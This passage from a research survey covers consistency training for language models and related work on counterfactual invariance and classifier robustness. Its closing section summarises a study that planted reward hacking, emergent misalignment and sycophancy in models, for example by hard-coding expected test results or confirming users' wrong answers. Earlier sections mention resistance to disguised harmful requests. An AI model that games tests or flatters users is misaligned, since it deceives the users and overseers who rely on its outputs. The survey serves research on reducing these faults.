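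Using both penalties gave almost the same result as BCT alone. The best weight for ACT was only 0.0001, so BCT may have dominated the training. Stale targets were less harmful here than in the sycophancy tests, and the model answered more of the harmless requests when trained on stale targets than on fresh ones. Targets from a model one generation old may be recent enough.

### Penalties on attention and feed-forward activations

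Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads compute weights that control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's activations separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a consistency penalty for each part.

The attention penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a head's weights on the clean prompt and on the cued prompt, averaged over heads, tokens and layers. It is meant to stop the cue from drawing attention away from the question. The feed-forward penalty is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, so it compares their direction and ignores their size. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a squared difference of 5 but a cosine penalty of zero. Both methods train only the attention part of the network, so the model must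 learn to pass the same information to an unchanged feed-forward block.

Gautam and colleagues compared four methods on five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On new questions with suggested answers, the cue kept 78% of its influence after BCT, 19% after feed-forward matching, 4% after ACT and about 2% after attention matching. The three activation methods did much worse on a different set of sycophancy questions, where a model that ignored the user would agree half the time. They lowered agreement from 90% to between 80% and 84%, while BCT lowered it to 78%. So the activation methods greatly reduced the cue's influence only when the cue resembled the training data.

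The results for disguised harmful requests depended on the model. On one test, the models answered an average of 35% of the requests before attention matching and 27% after it. But for Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 6% to 27%. BCT had almost no effect on average, although Irpan and colleagues had found it very effective. The two groups used different training data and settings, which evidently matter a great deal.

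Activation methods are poorly suited to some problems. If a user supplies the opening words of the model's reply, that text comes after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without it and activation methods have nothing to correct. BCT trains on the reply, and it eliminated the extra compliance that such openings cause. Gautam and colleagues also studied conversations in which a user rejects one answer after another until Gemma's replies sound frustrated. BCT almost eliminated the frustrated tone, while all three activation methods made it worse. In a plain-language summary, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend activation methods when every relevant token in the cued prompt has a counterpart in the clean one, and BCT when the problem develops during the reply.

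Training on one problem can also affect another. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT to refuse disguised requests reduced the influence of suggested answers by 58%, although the model complied with harmful requests about as often as before. Training it to stay calm under rejection raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

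### Training on the model's answers to cued prompts

BCT collects its target answers from clean prompts once, before training, so the model never trains on a reply that has already started to follow the cue. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model answer the cued prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model then takes the clean prompt followed by that answer and computes how probable each of the answer's tokens would have been without the cue.

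For each token, the training signal is

δ = ln(probability with the cue) − ln(probability for the frozen copy without it).

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer, A, a probability of 0.6 with the cue, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1 without the cue. If the model samples A, δ is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, and training makes A less likely. If it samples the other answer, B, δ is ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81, and training makes B more likely. The average δ over many samples is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75, which is the KL divergence from the prediction with the cue to the one without it.

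Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with BCT on two problems, sycophancy and disguised harmful requests, using three models for each. In the sycophancy tests, which used models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, the original models gave the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. For disguised harmful requests, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. On two Qwen models, the attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of the test requests after BCT, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods were about equally robust, but BCT made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

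The methods differed most in their side effects. After BCT training against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, compared with at most about seven after on-policy training. After BCT training to refuse harmful requests, its accuracy fell below 10% on all three tests.

This comparison probably understates how well BCT can work. In the sycophancy experiment, on-policy training used four answers per prompt, while BCT used one. The BCT training set also seems to have contained only cued prompts, without the general instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed in to preserve the model's other abilities.

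The same procedure can teach a model to act as if a missing piece of text were there. Han and colleagues gave the model in training only a user's request, such as one for a recipe. The frozen copy also got a relevant safety fact, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers. On questions from new subject areas, on-policy training made two of three models better at raising such facts than ordinary fine-tuning did. The two methods did equally well on the third model.

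### Matching only how often a behaviour occurs

BCT, ACT and on-policy training constrain the whole answer or the activations that produce it. Imitating whole answers can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences its answer. Imran and colleagues therefore developed rate matching, which equalizes only how often a chosen behaviour, such as giving the suggested answer, occurs.

For each question, the model writes 128 answers to the clean prompt and 128 to the cued one. Let p be the share of cued answers that show the behaviour, and p₀ the share of clean answers that do. T is 1 if a particular cued answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for that answer is

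r = −(p − p₀)(T − p).

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14, so reinforcement learning makes the other answers more likely. When the rate with the cue has fallen to 10%, the rewards shrink to −0.045 and +0.005, and at 5% they are zero. Below 5% the signs reverse, so the method doesn't reward a model for avoiding an answer just because the user suggested it.

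Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts containing arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on much harder questions with six kinds of cue. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the five untrained cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced their average influence, because BCT made the model follow one of them, a planted earlier answer, more often. Even without cues, the models answered no more than about a quarter of the test questions correctly, so some of the changed answers were probably due to chance.

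Rate matching can also use the average or lowest rate across several prompts as its target, so it doesn't require a clean prompt. In principle this would suit option order, which has no clean version, but Imran and colleagues didn't test that cue.

### What each method needs, and how far it transfers

| Method | Data in the experiments | Computation | Access needed | Unseen kinds of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
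| BCT | from about 100 cued prompts to 14,000 | one clean answer per question, then ordinary fine-tuning | answers and fine-tuning | moderate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes none for other models |
| ACT, attention and feed-forward matching | from about 200 prompt pairs to several thousand | no answers to generate | internal activations | weaker than for the trained cue |
| On-policy training | 14,222 prompt pairs for sycophancy, 100 for harmful requests | new answers at every step, scored by a frozen copy | token probabilities and fine-tuning | not tested for sycophancy |
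| Rate matching | 64 or 1,213 questions | 256 answers per question | answers and reinforcement learning | as good as BCT or better in two direct comparisons |

Rate matching needs less data than BCT but more computation. In Imran and colleagues' experiments, BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect, while rate matching needed only 64 questions. But training on those questions required generating 16,384 answers, about eight times as many as BCT's 2,048 cued examples. On-policy training is also more expensive than BCT. Han and colleagues' sycophancy runs took about 16 hours and $17 each, compared with 25 minutes and $1.50 for BCT.

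Activation methods can take little compute if the trainer has access to the model's internals. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compute the clean activations once and store them, so each training step processes only the cued prompt.

Results differ on which method reduces sycophancy best, partly because each paper used its own data and settings. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching by training models on the same 1,213 questions with suggested answers. On Gemma 2 2B, BCT and rate matching removed at least three-quarters of the trained cue's influence, and the other two methods removed about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching removed nearly all of it and BCT removed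 the least.

All four methods had less effect on five kinds of cue that were not used in training, and BCT barely changed how often Llama followed them. Rate matching transferred best on both models, but Gemma's result was inflated by a preference for answer D. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will often appear to resist cues that point to A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this, rate matching kept a clear lead on Llama but did about as well as BCT on Gemma.

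Moving the cue also weakened the effect of training, in which every cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama follow it slightly more than the original model did. Rate matching on Llama depended least on the cue's position. Training BCT with cues in four places made it work at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning.

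The most serious side effect is that training also makes models less likely to follow correct cues. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and added one that pointed either to the correct answer or to another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. Each training method reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount. A model can minimize each of these training objectives by ignoring the cue altogether, and about 80% of the training cues were wrong. Gupta and colleagues also tried two versions of BCT whose targets depended on whether the cue was correct. Neither taught the models to tell correct cues from wrong ones, and both mostly weakened the training.

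## When should a prediction change after all?

A generator can make exactly the requested change, such as altering the lighting in a photo without removing a smile, but this doesn't establish whether the change should affect the answer. Replacing one group's name with another in an online comment can leave an insult intact or remove it. Even a factor that has no bearing on the answer may influence evidence that the model needs.

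### Invariance defined through causes

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that covers both problems. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z a nuisance factor. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives the same output whichever value Z takes, so f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

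The definition applies to everything that Z influences. If Z is the genre of a film, changing it might alter a review's jokes, its length and the actors it names. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the input into three parts: one that Z does not influence, one that Z influences but that has no causal link to the label, and one that has causal links to both Z and the label. An invariant predictor can use only the first part, so it can't use any information about the label in the third.

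### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Suppose a model reads a product review and predicts whether other shoppers will mark it as helpful. Shoppers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. Sentiment is the nuisance factor, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't affect the prediction.

Now suppose a model reads a film review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. The reviewer's opinion shaped the text, so here the label causes the text. The nuisance factor is genre, so replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romance actor, shouldn't change the predicted rating.

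A nuisance factor and the label can be correlated even if neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, where both have a common cause. For example, people who buy books might write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. The other is selection, where the data contain only some of the cases. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset.

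Each situation gives a different statistical test that every invariant predictor must pass:

| Situation | Predictions of an invariant model | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label, with confounding | independent of Z | distance between the predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1 |
| Label causes text | independent of Z among examples with the same label | the same distance, computed separately for each label and added up |

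If the text causes the label and the correlation comes from selection, the second test applies, provided the correlation is purely spurious. It is purely spurious if the part of the text that Z doesn't influence, together with Z, contains everything the text reveals about the label. The penalties measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of predictions have the same distribution. They require no generated variants, only a record of Z for each training example.

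### How the wrong penalty goes wrong

An invariant model usually can't pass both tests. Suppose that 70% of the romantic comedies in a dataset have good ratings but only 30% of the horror films do, and that the two genres are equally common. A perfectly accurate model predicts "good" for 70% of the romantic comedies and 30% of the horror films. It passes the second test because it treats well-rated films of both genres alike. But the first penalty is above zero, and the model can eliminate it only by getting at least 20% of the reviews wrong.

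The opposite mistake can happen with helpfulness votes. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and the rest are vague, book reviews are always positive, and clothing reviews are always negative. Book buyers mark every detailed review and half of the vague ones as helpful. Clothing buyers mark half of the detailed reviews and none of the vague ones. A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review and "unhelpful" for every vague one is invariant to sentiment. Yet among reviews that shoppers did find helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 67% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones, so the second penalty would push the model away from this behaviour.

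Even the right test checks only a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance. A model could answer "good" for half of the reviews in each genre and still reverse its answer on every review when that review's genre is changed. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that passing such tests puts no limit on how often such reversals occur. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and note that comparing predictions on actual pairs, X(z) and X(z′), avoids it. This is a strong argument for generated variants, if the generator is good enough.

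### What the matching penalty achieved

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with each penalty on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In an artificial test, they attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", so that the ending correlated with the review's score. The score causes the text, so the second penalty was the right one. With that penalty, 1.4% of answers changed with the ending, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the first. Strong versions of the first penalty also made the model less accurate.

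In a more natural test, the researchers treated sentiment as the nuisance factor and swapped positive and negative adjectives. One group of models predicted helpfulness votes, and another predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing". The product determines what people write, so in the second task the label causes the text. The penalty that matched the task's causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. On the clothing task, the wrong penalty made them more sensitive.

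They also varied the correlation between sentiment and the label. In the training data, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the label "helpful". On data where the shares were 80% and 20%, a classifier without a penalty did worse than random guessing. Classifiers with the matching penalty did much better there, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, where the spurious correlation would have helped them.

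A third test used pairs of sentences in which the second sentence often contains a word such as "not" when it contradicts the first. The matching penalty substantially improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and the other penalty didn't. But when the matching penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair.

### When invariance costs accuracy

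These results fit a theorem about new data in which the spurious correlation changes but the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label stay the same. If the label causes the text, the invariant predictor that is most accurate in training is also the most accurate invariant predictor on the new data. If the text causes the label, the same result requires further assumptions, including that the correlation is purely spurious.

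The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other, and a predictor that isn't invariant may be better everywhere. Suppose a rash appears in every adult who has a certain disease and in nobody else. The disease and the patient's age both affect the rash, so it belongs to the third part of the input. A model that must give the same diagnosis whatever the patient's age has to ignore the rash, because an adult with the rash would not have it if they were a child. If half of the patients have the disease and, independently, half are adults, a model whose only input is the rash is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an invariant model.

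However the correlation between age and disease changed, the rash would still be proof of the disease. Veitch and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, invariance is the best protection against the worst possible change in the correlation. One condition is that the third part adds no information beyond what is in the first part and Z. When these conditions hold, a predictor that exploits the correlation in one dataset will do worse in another where the correlation is reversed.

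Fawkes and Evans prove that if the nuisance factor influences every feature, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are constant ones, which give the same prediction for every input. They point out that this matters for fairness, because many researchers think that a person's race or sex affects nearly everything recorded about them.

### Models that ignore too much

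A model is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer after a change that should alter it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this in networks that nobody had trained to be invariant. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its final numbers to a picture. Only some of those numbers, the logits, determine the answer. They combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet categories as the first. A gradient search produced pictures with the same effect for a standard ResNet.

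Their explanation is that the ordinary loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, not all of it. To test this, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet made no mistakes on the training set, but it had learned to ignore the digit's shape, and its error rate without the pixel was 73.8%.

They then trained a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the first didn't use, and trained the network to prevent this. That forced the evidence about the label into the logits. The reversible network's error rate without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still high.

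Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks trained to give the same answer after any small change to the pixels. They altered handwritten digits within the permitted limits, for instance turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and asked 40 people to label the results. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic method changed the digit people saw in 37 of 100 images. Altering images by hand changed it in 88% of 50 images.

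On the automatically altered images that showed a different digit, an ordinary network's predictions matched people's labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a network designed to withstand pixel changes, matched them 8% of the time. For another network, earlier researchers had proved an accuracy of at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was mathematically correct, but it counted the original label as correct even when the change made people see a different digit. On all 100 automatically altered images, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

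Choosing a better limit doesn't solve the problem. Moving a digit slightly sideways can change some pixels from black to white, while a change of 0.4 per pixel can turn it into another digit, so any limit that permits the harmless shift also permits the harmful edit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task. Adding small rotations and shifts to training made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still agreed with them less often than an ordinary network did.

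Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. One of their classifiers estimated a 92.2% probability that "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" were duplicate questions. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in the first question raised the probability to 97.6%.

Researchers trained models on random synonym replacements and then searched for replacements that caused mistakes. They tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on a task about how two sentences relate logically. They found harmful synonyms for 31% of examples before this training and 10% after it. They also searched for a single antonym that should have changed the model's answer but didn't, and found one for 56% of examples before the training and 67% after. Accuracy on unaltered text fell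 by less than two points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. The researchers assumed that an antonym changes the correct answer, which is usually but not always true.

### Swapping identity terms in online comments

Toxicity classifiers estimate whether a comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report that an ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. Both sentences are harmless, so they should get the same score.

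"That's so gay" is a common insult, but replacing "gay" with "straight" makes the remark harmless. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier forced to give both remarks the same score will either flag the harmless one or miss the insult, and missed insults harm the group the classifier is supposed to protect.

Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a consistency penalty to the ordinary loss:

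J(f(x), y) + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the logit, and x′ is the comment x with each identity term randomly replaced by another. For the sentences about gay and straight people, the logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty is about 7.8 times λ.

Garg and colleagues trained the classifiers on Wikipedia comments, using a list of 35 identity terms for swapping. They compared the penalty with ordinary augmentation and with "blindness", which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The table shows how much swapping an identity term changes the toxicity score on average, for comments of up to ten words from another forum.

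| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, terms not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

The penalty almost eliminated the differences for terms used in training, while augmentation barely reduced them on non-toxic comments. Every method helped only a little with new terms. With λ = 5, the sentences about gay and straight people both scored 0.14. All the methods ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones about equally well, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is random).

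This overall measure doesn't show how the errors changed in comments that mentioned a group. There, classifiers with a stronger penalty wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. The classifier with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The same classifier corrected 20 of the ordinary one's mistakes, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. Forcing equal predictions on asymmetric pairs therefore explains perhaps only a third of the missed comments.

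Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, but with λ = 1, the average difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned nearly the same internal representation for all identity terms, and it used that representation in every comment. Similarly, language models trained against misleading cues stopped following correct ones.

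Language models also face questions where the correct answer depends on a person's group. A shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but US law requires reasonable accommodation for religious dress such as a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these questions. Telling three of the larger models to avoid bias nearly always made them worse at recognizing legitimate differences. Half of the questions rest on value judgements that people can dispute, such as whether a stereotype about a vulnerable group does more harm than one about another group.

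A newer study suggests that the models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. On the questions about values, this gave the best score for recognizing differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. That score leaves out the questions where groups should be treated alike, so a model could raise it by drawing distinctions too often. Neither study trained the models, so neither shows what consistency training would do.

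### Training on pairs whose answers should differ

One remedy for excessive invariance is to add a second kind of pair to training, in which a small change does alter the answer. Chen and colleagues did this with antonyms. Their loss includes the term

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)),

where d is the distance between the network's internal representations of two texts. The term is zero only when the version with an antonym is farther from the original than the version with synonyms, by at least a margin m. The table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns give the share of examples on which a search found a replacement that the model handled wrongly.

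| Task and training | Accuracy | Antonyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Synonyms only | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 90.8% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| Synonyms only | 90.9% | 50.1% | 4.8% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

Training on both kinds of pair reduced both kinds of mistake compared with ordinary training, without lowering accuracy. It still sacrificed some protection against synonyms, so it reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it. The tests used the same kinds of word replacement as the training, so the benefit may be smaller for other changes.

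People can also write the pairs. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used sentence pairs that people had edited just enough to change the correct label. When edited pairs replaced some of the original ones in a training set of 8,300 examples, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.1% on edited test pairs but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on original ones. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs reached 64.3% on the edited test pairs, less than the model trained on 8,300 examples that included edited pairs.

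Such edits can introduce a bias of their own. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses cases where several features determine the label but editors change only some of them. If editors always turn a positive film review into a negative one by replacing the adjectives, the comments on the plot stay the same while the label changes. A model may then learn to ignore comments on the plot, which again makes it too invariant. More varied edits should help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger edits that change a text's sentiment. Training on these examples improved sentiment classifiers on familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

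Training only on changes that should alter the prediction causes the opposite failure, in which the model also reacts to changes that should not. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) examines models that score how well a caption fits a picture. After training on captions with small changes that made them wrong, such as "cat" for "dog", the models gave low scores to altered captions even when the meaning was the same.

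A loss can include a penalty for each requirement if someone specifies which features should affect the answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) does this for facial movements and emotions. Removing a relevant movement must change the emotion's logit by at least a margin in the expected direction, and removing an irrelevant one must leave the logit unchanged. If the margin is 1 and removing the raised corners of the mouth lowers the happiness logit only from 3 to 2.6, the first penalty is 0.6, the amount by which the change falls short of the margin. If removing an irrelevant eyebrow movement lowers the logit from 3 to 2.5, the second penalty is the square of the change, 0.25.

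*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ in quality and on pairs that the model should score as ties. One way to produce a tie is to pair two answers to one question with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so differences in style shouldn't affect the score. Another way is to restore the quality of a worsened answer and label it as a tie with the original, which teaches the model to ignore any remaining differences in style. According to the paper, this second method misses stylistic features that change along with quality. If better answers also tend to be longer, for example, restoring the quality restores the length too, so the pair can't teach the model to ignore length.

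## Can consistency training strengthen a model's faults?

A consistency penalty can't correct a mistake that a model makes on every wording of a question, because its predictions already match. If the model makes the mistake on most wordings, training can spread it to the rest, as probably happened with majority-vote targets on the questions about word senses.

Training on a model's own answers doesn't have to strengthen its habits. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with the user 60% of the time. If the training data are random samples of its answers, about 60% of them contain the mistake, so training should not push the rate in either direction. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that the expected gradient on such samples is zero. In its experiment, a single pass over exact samples left the entropy of a model's answers flat for five rounds. But if a program keeps only the most likely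 answer to each question, every target could contain the mistake. In a test with only one training run, selecting answers by the model's own confidence made it more overconfident.

### Planting a fault and training on top of it

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model already has a fault. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned each to show one of four faults. With five repetitions for the five smaller models and one for the two largest, this produced 108 faulty models. The faults were:

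- **Reward hacking:** getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad example, here risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. About 20 training examples, in which the user was always right, were enough to cause this.
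- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".

In a typical run, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to hack rewards and did so about 76% of the time. It then answered 500 new prompts several times each, and a program chose one answer per prompt as a training target. After the model trained on these targets, the researchers again measured how often it hacked rewards.

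Only three of the seven consistency methods compare different versions of an input. Bias-augmented and activation consistency training (BCT and ACT) use pairs of clean and cued prompts. Multi-view consistency prompts the model to answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and in a structured data format. It keeps the direct answer if at least one of the other two answers matches it.

The other four methods don't vary the question. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. Diverse decoding uses different search procedures to produce three answers, and a separate ranking model chooses among them. In self-refinement, the model improves its draft. In self-rewarding, it grades its answer from 0 to 5, and the grade becomes part of the training text.

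### Which faults grew?

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The first row gives the average rate before consistency training.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
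| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Across all methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25%, and spurious correlations fell in 50%, the rate expected by chance.

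The direction of these effects is better established than their size, because results varied widely between runs. After self-refinement, for example, sycophancy rose by an average of 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 16.8. Considered individually, only self-confidence and ACT raised sycophancy often enough to pass the paper's strict significance test.

BCT and ACT had by far the largest effects, but they may have damaged the models. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities may also be unable to cheat. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the paper's MMLU averages for each starting model are inconsistent with its averages for each method.

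### Does choosing the highest-scoring answer matter?

Several of the methods generate candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of a fault never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random candidate, and adding candidates can't reduce that likelihood. If the probability never rises with the score, the selected answer is at most as likely to show the fault, and adding candidates can't increase that likelihood.

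Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then sycophantic half the time. If the highest-scoring of three candidates is selected, there is an 87.5% chance that it comes from the high-scoring half, so it is sycophantic in 0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 40% = 57.5% of cases. With ten candidates, the figure is almost 60%, which is the most that selection can produce here.

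In the experiments, the score was usually a poor predictor of misbehaviour. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the rate of misbehaviour typically varied by less than ten percentage points between groups. For one large model, reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%, so selection could have changed its rate by only a few points. They also tested three methods with different numbers of candidates. All three reduced reward hacking more with one candidate, which involves no selection, than with 16.

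The source of the answers seemed to matter more. Replacing half of the targets with answers from another 8-billion-parameter model made reward hacking fall further, while using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model almost eliminated the fall. The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret because the paper reports a 39% drop, which can't be in percentage points, since the starting rate was 22.78%.

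As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on its own most likely answer to each prompt, without sampling or scoring. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than self-confidence, multi-view consistency or self-rewarding did. Diverse decoding did far better than the control. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effects come from a shift in the distribution of the training text rather than from selection. They infer this mainly by ruling out selection, and they acknowledge that they lack a complete causal explanation.

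Superficial features of the text could be part of that shift. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could make models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. Africa and Mani capped generated answers at 256 tokens, which might have had a similar effect.

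The cause of the rise in sycophancy is less clear. The control lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five methods that generate targets raised it. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection and refinement contribute. But only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in matched runs, and the control also used a different sampling temperature from most of the methods. Diverse decoding also selects answers, yet it slightly lowered sycophancy. Sycophancy also did not vary with score, which is further evidence against selection as the main cause.

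When an external reward model chose the answers, sycophancy still rose in 18 of 20 runs, but only by 1.5 points on average. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a model judging its own answers.

### Why might one fault survive and another fade?

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training preserves behaviour that stays the same across samples and prompts, and weakens behaviour that varies. Suppose a model cheats on 75% of its attempts at a task, using five different methods 15% of the time each, and solves the task honestly on the other 25%. The honest solution is then the most common answer, so a method that favours agreement between samples would reduce cheating. If the model instead agreed with the user in the same words 75% of the time, the same method would increase sycophancy.

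One test of this idea compared answers from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Reward hacks varied much more, and included repeating a question to inflate a count and guessing the test cases.

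This evidence is limited because it compares two models instead of repeated answers from one, and covers only two of the faults. Relying on the word "ambiance" also looks like a stable habit, but consistency training didn't strengthen it overall.

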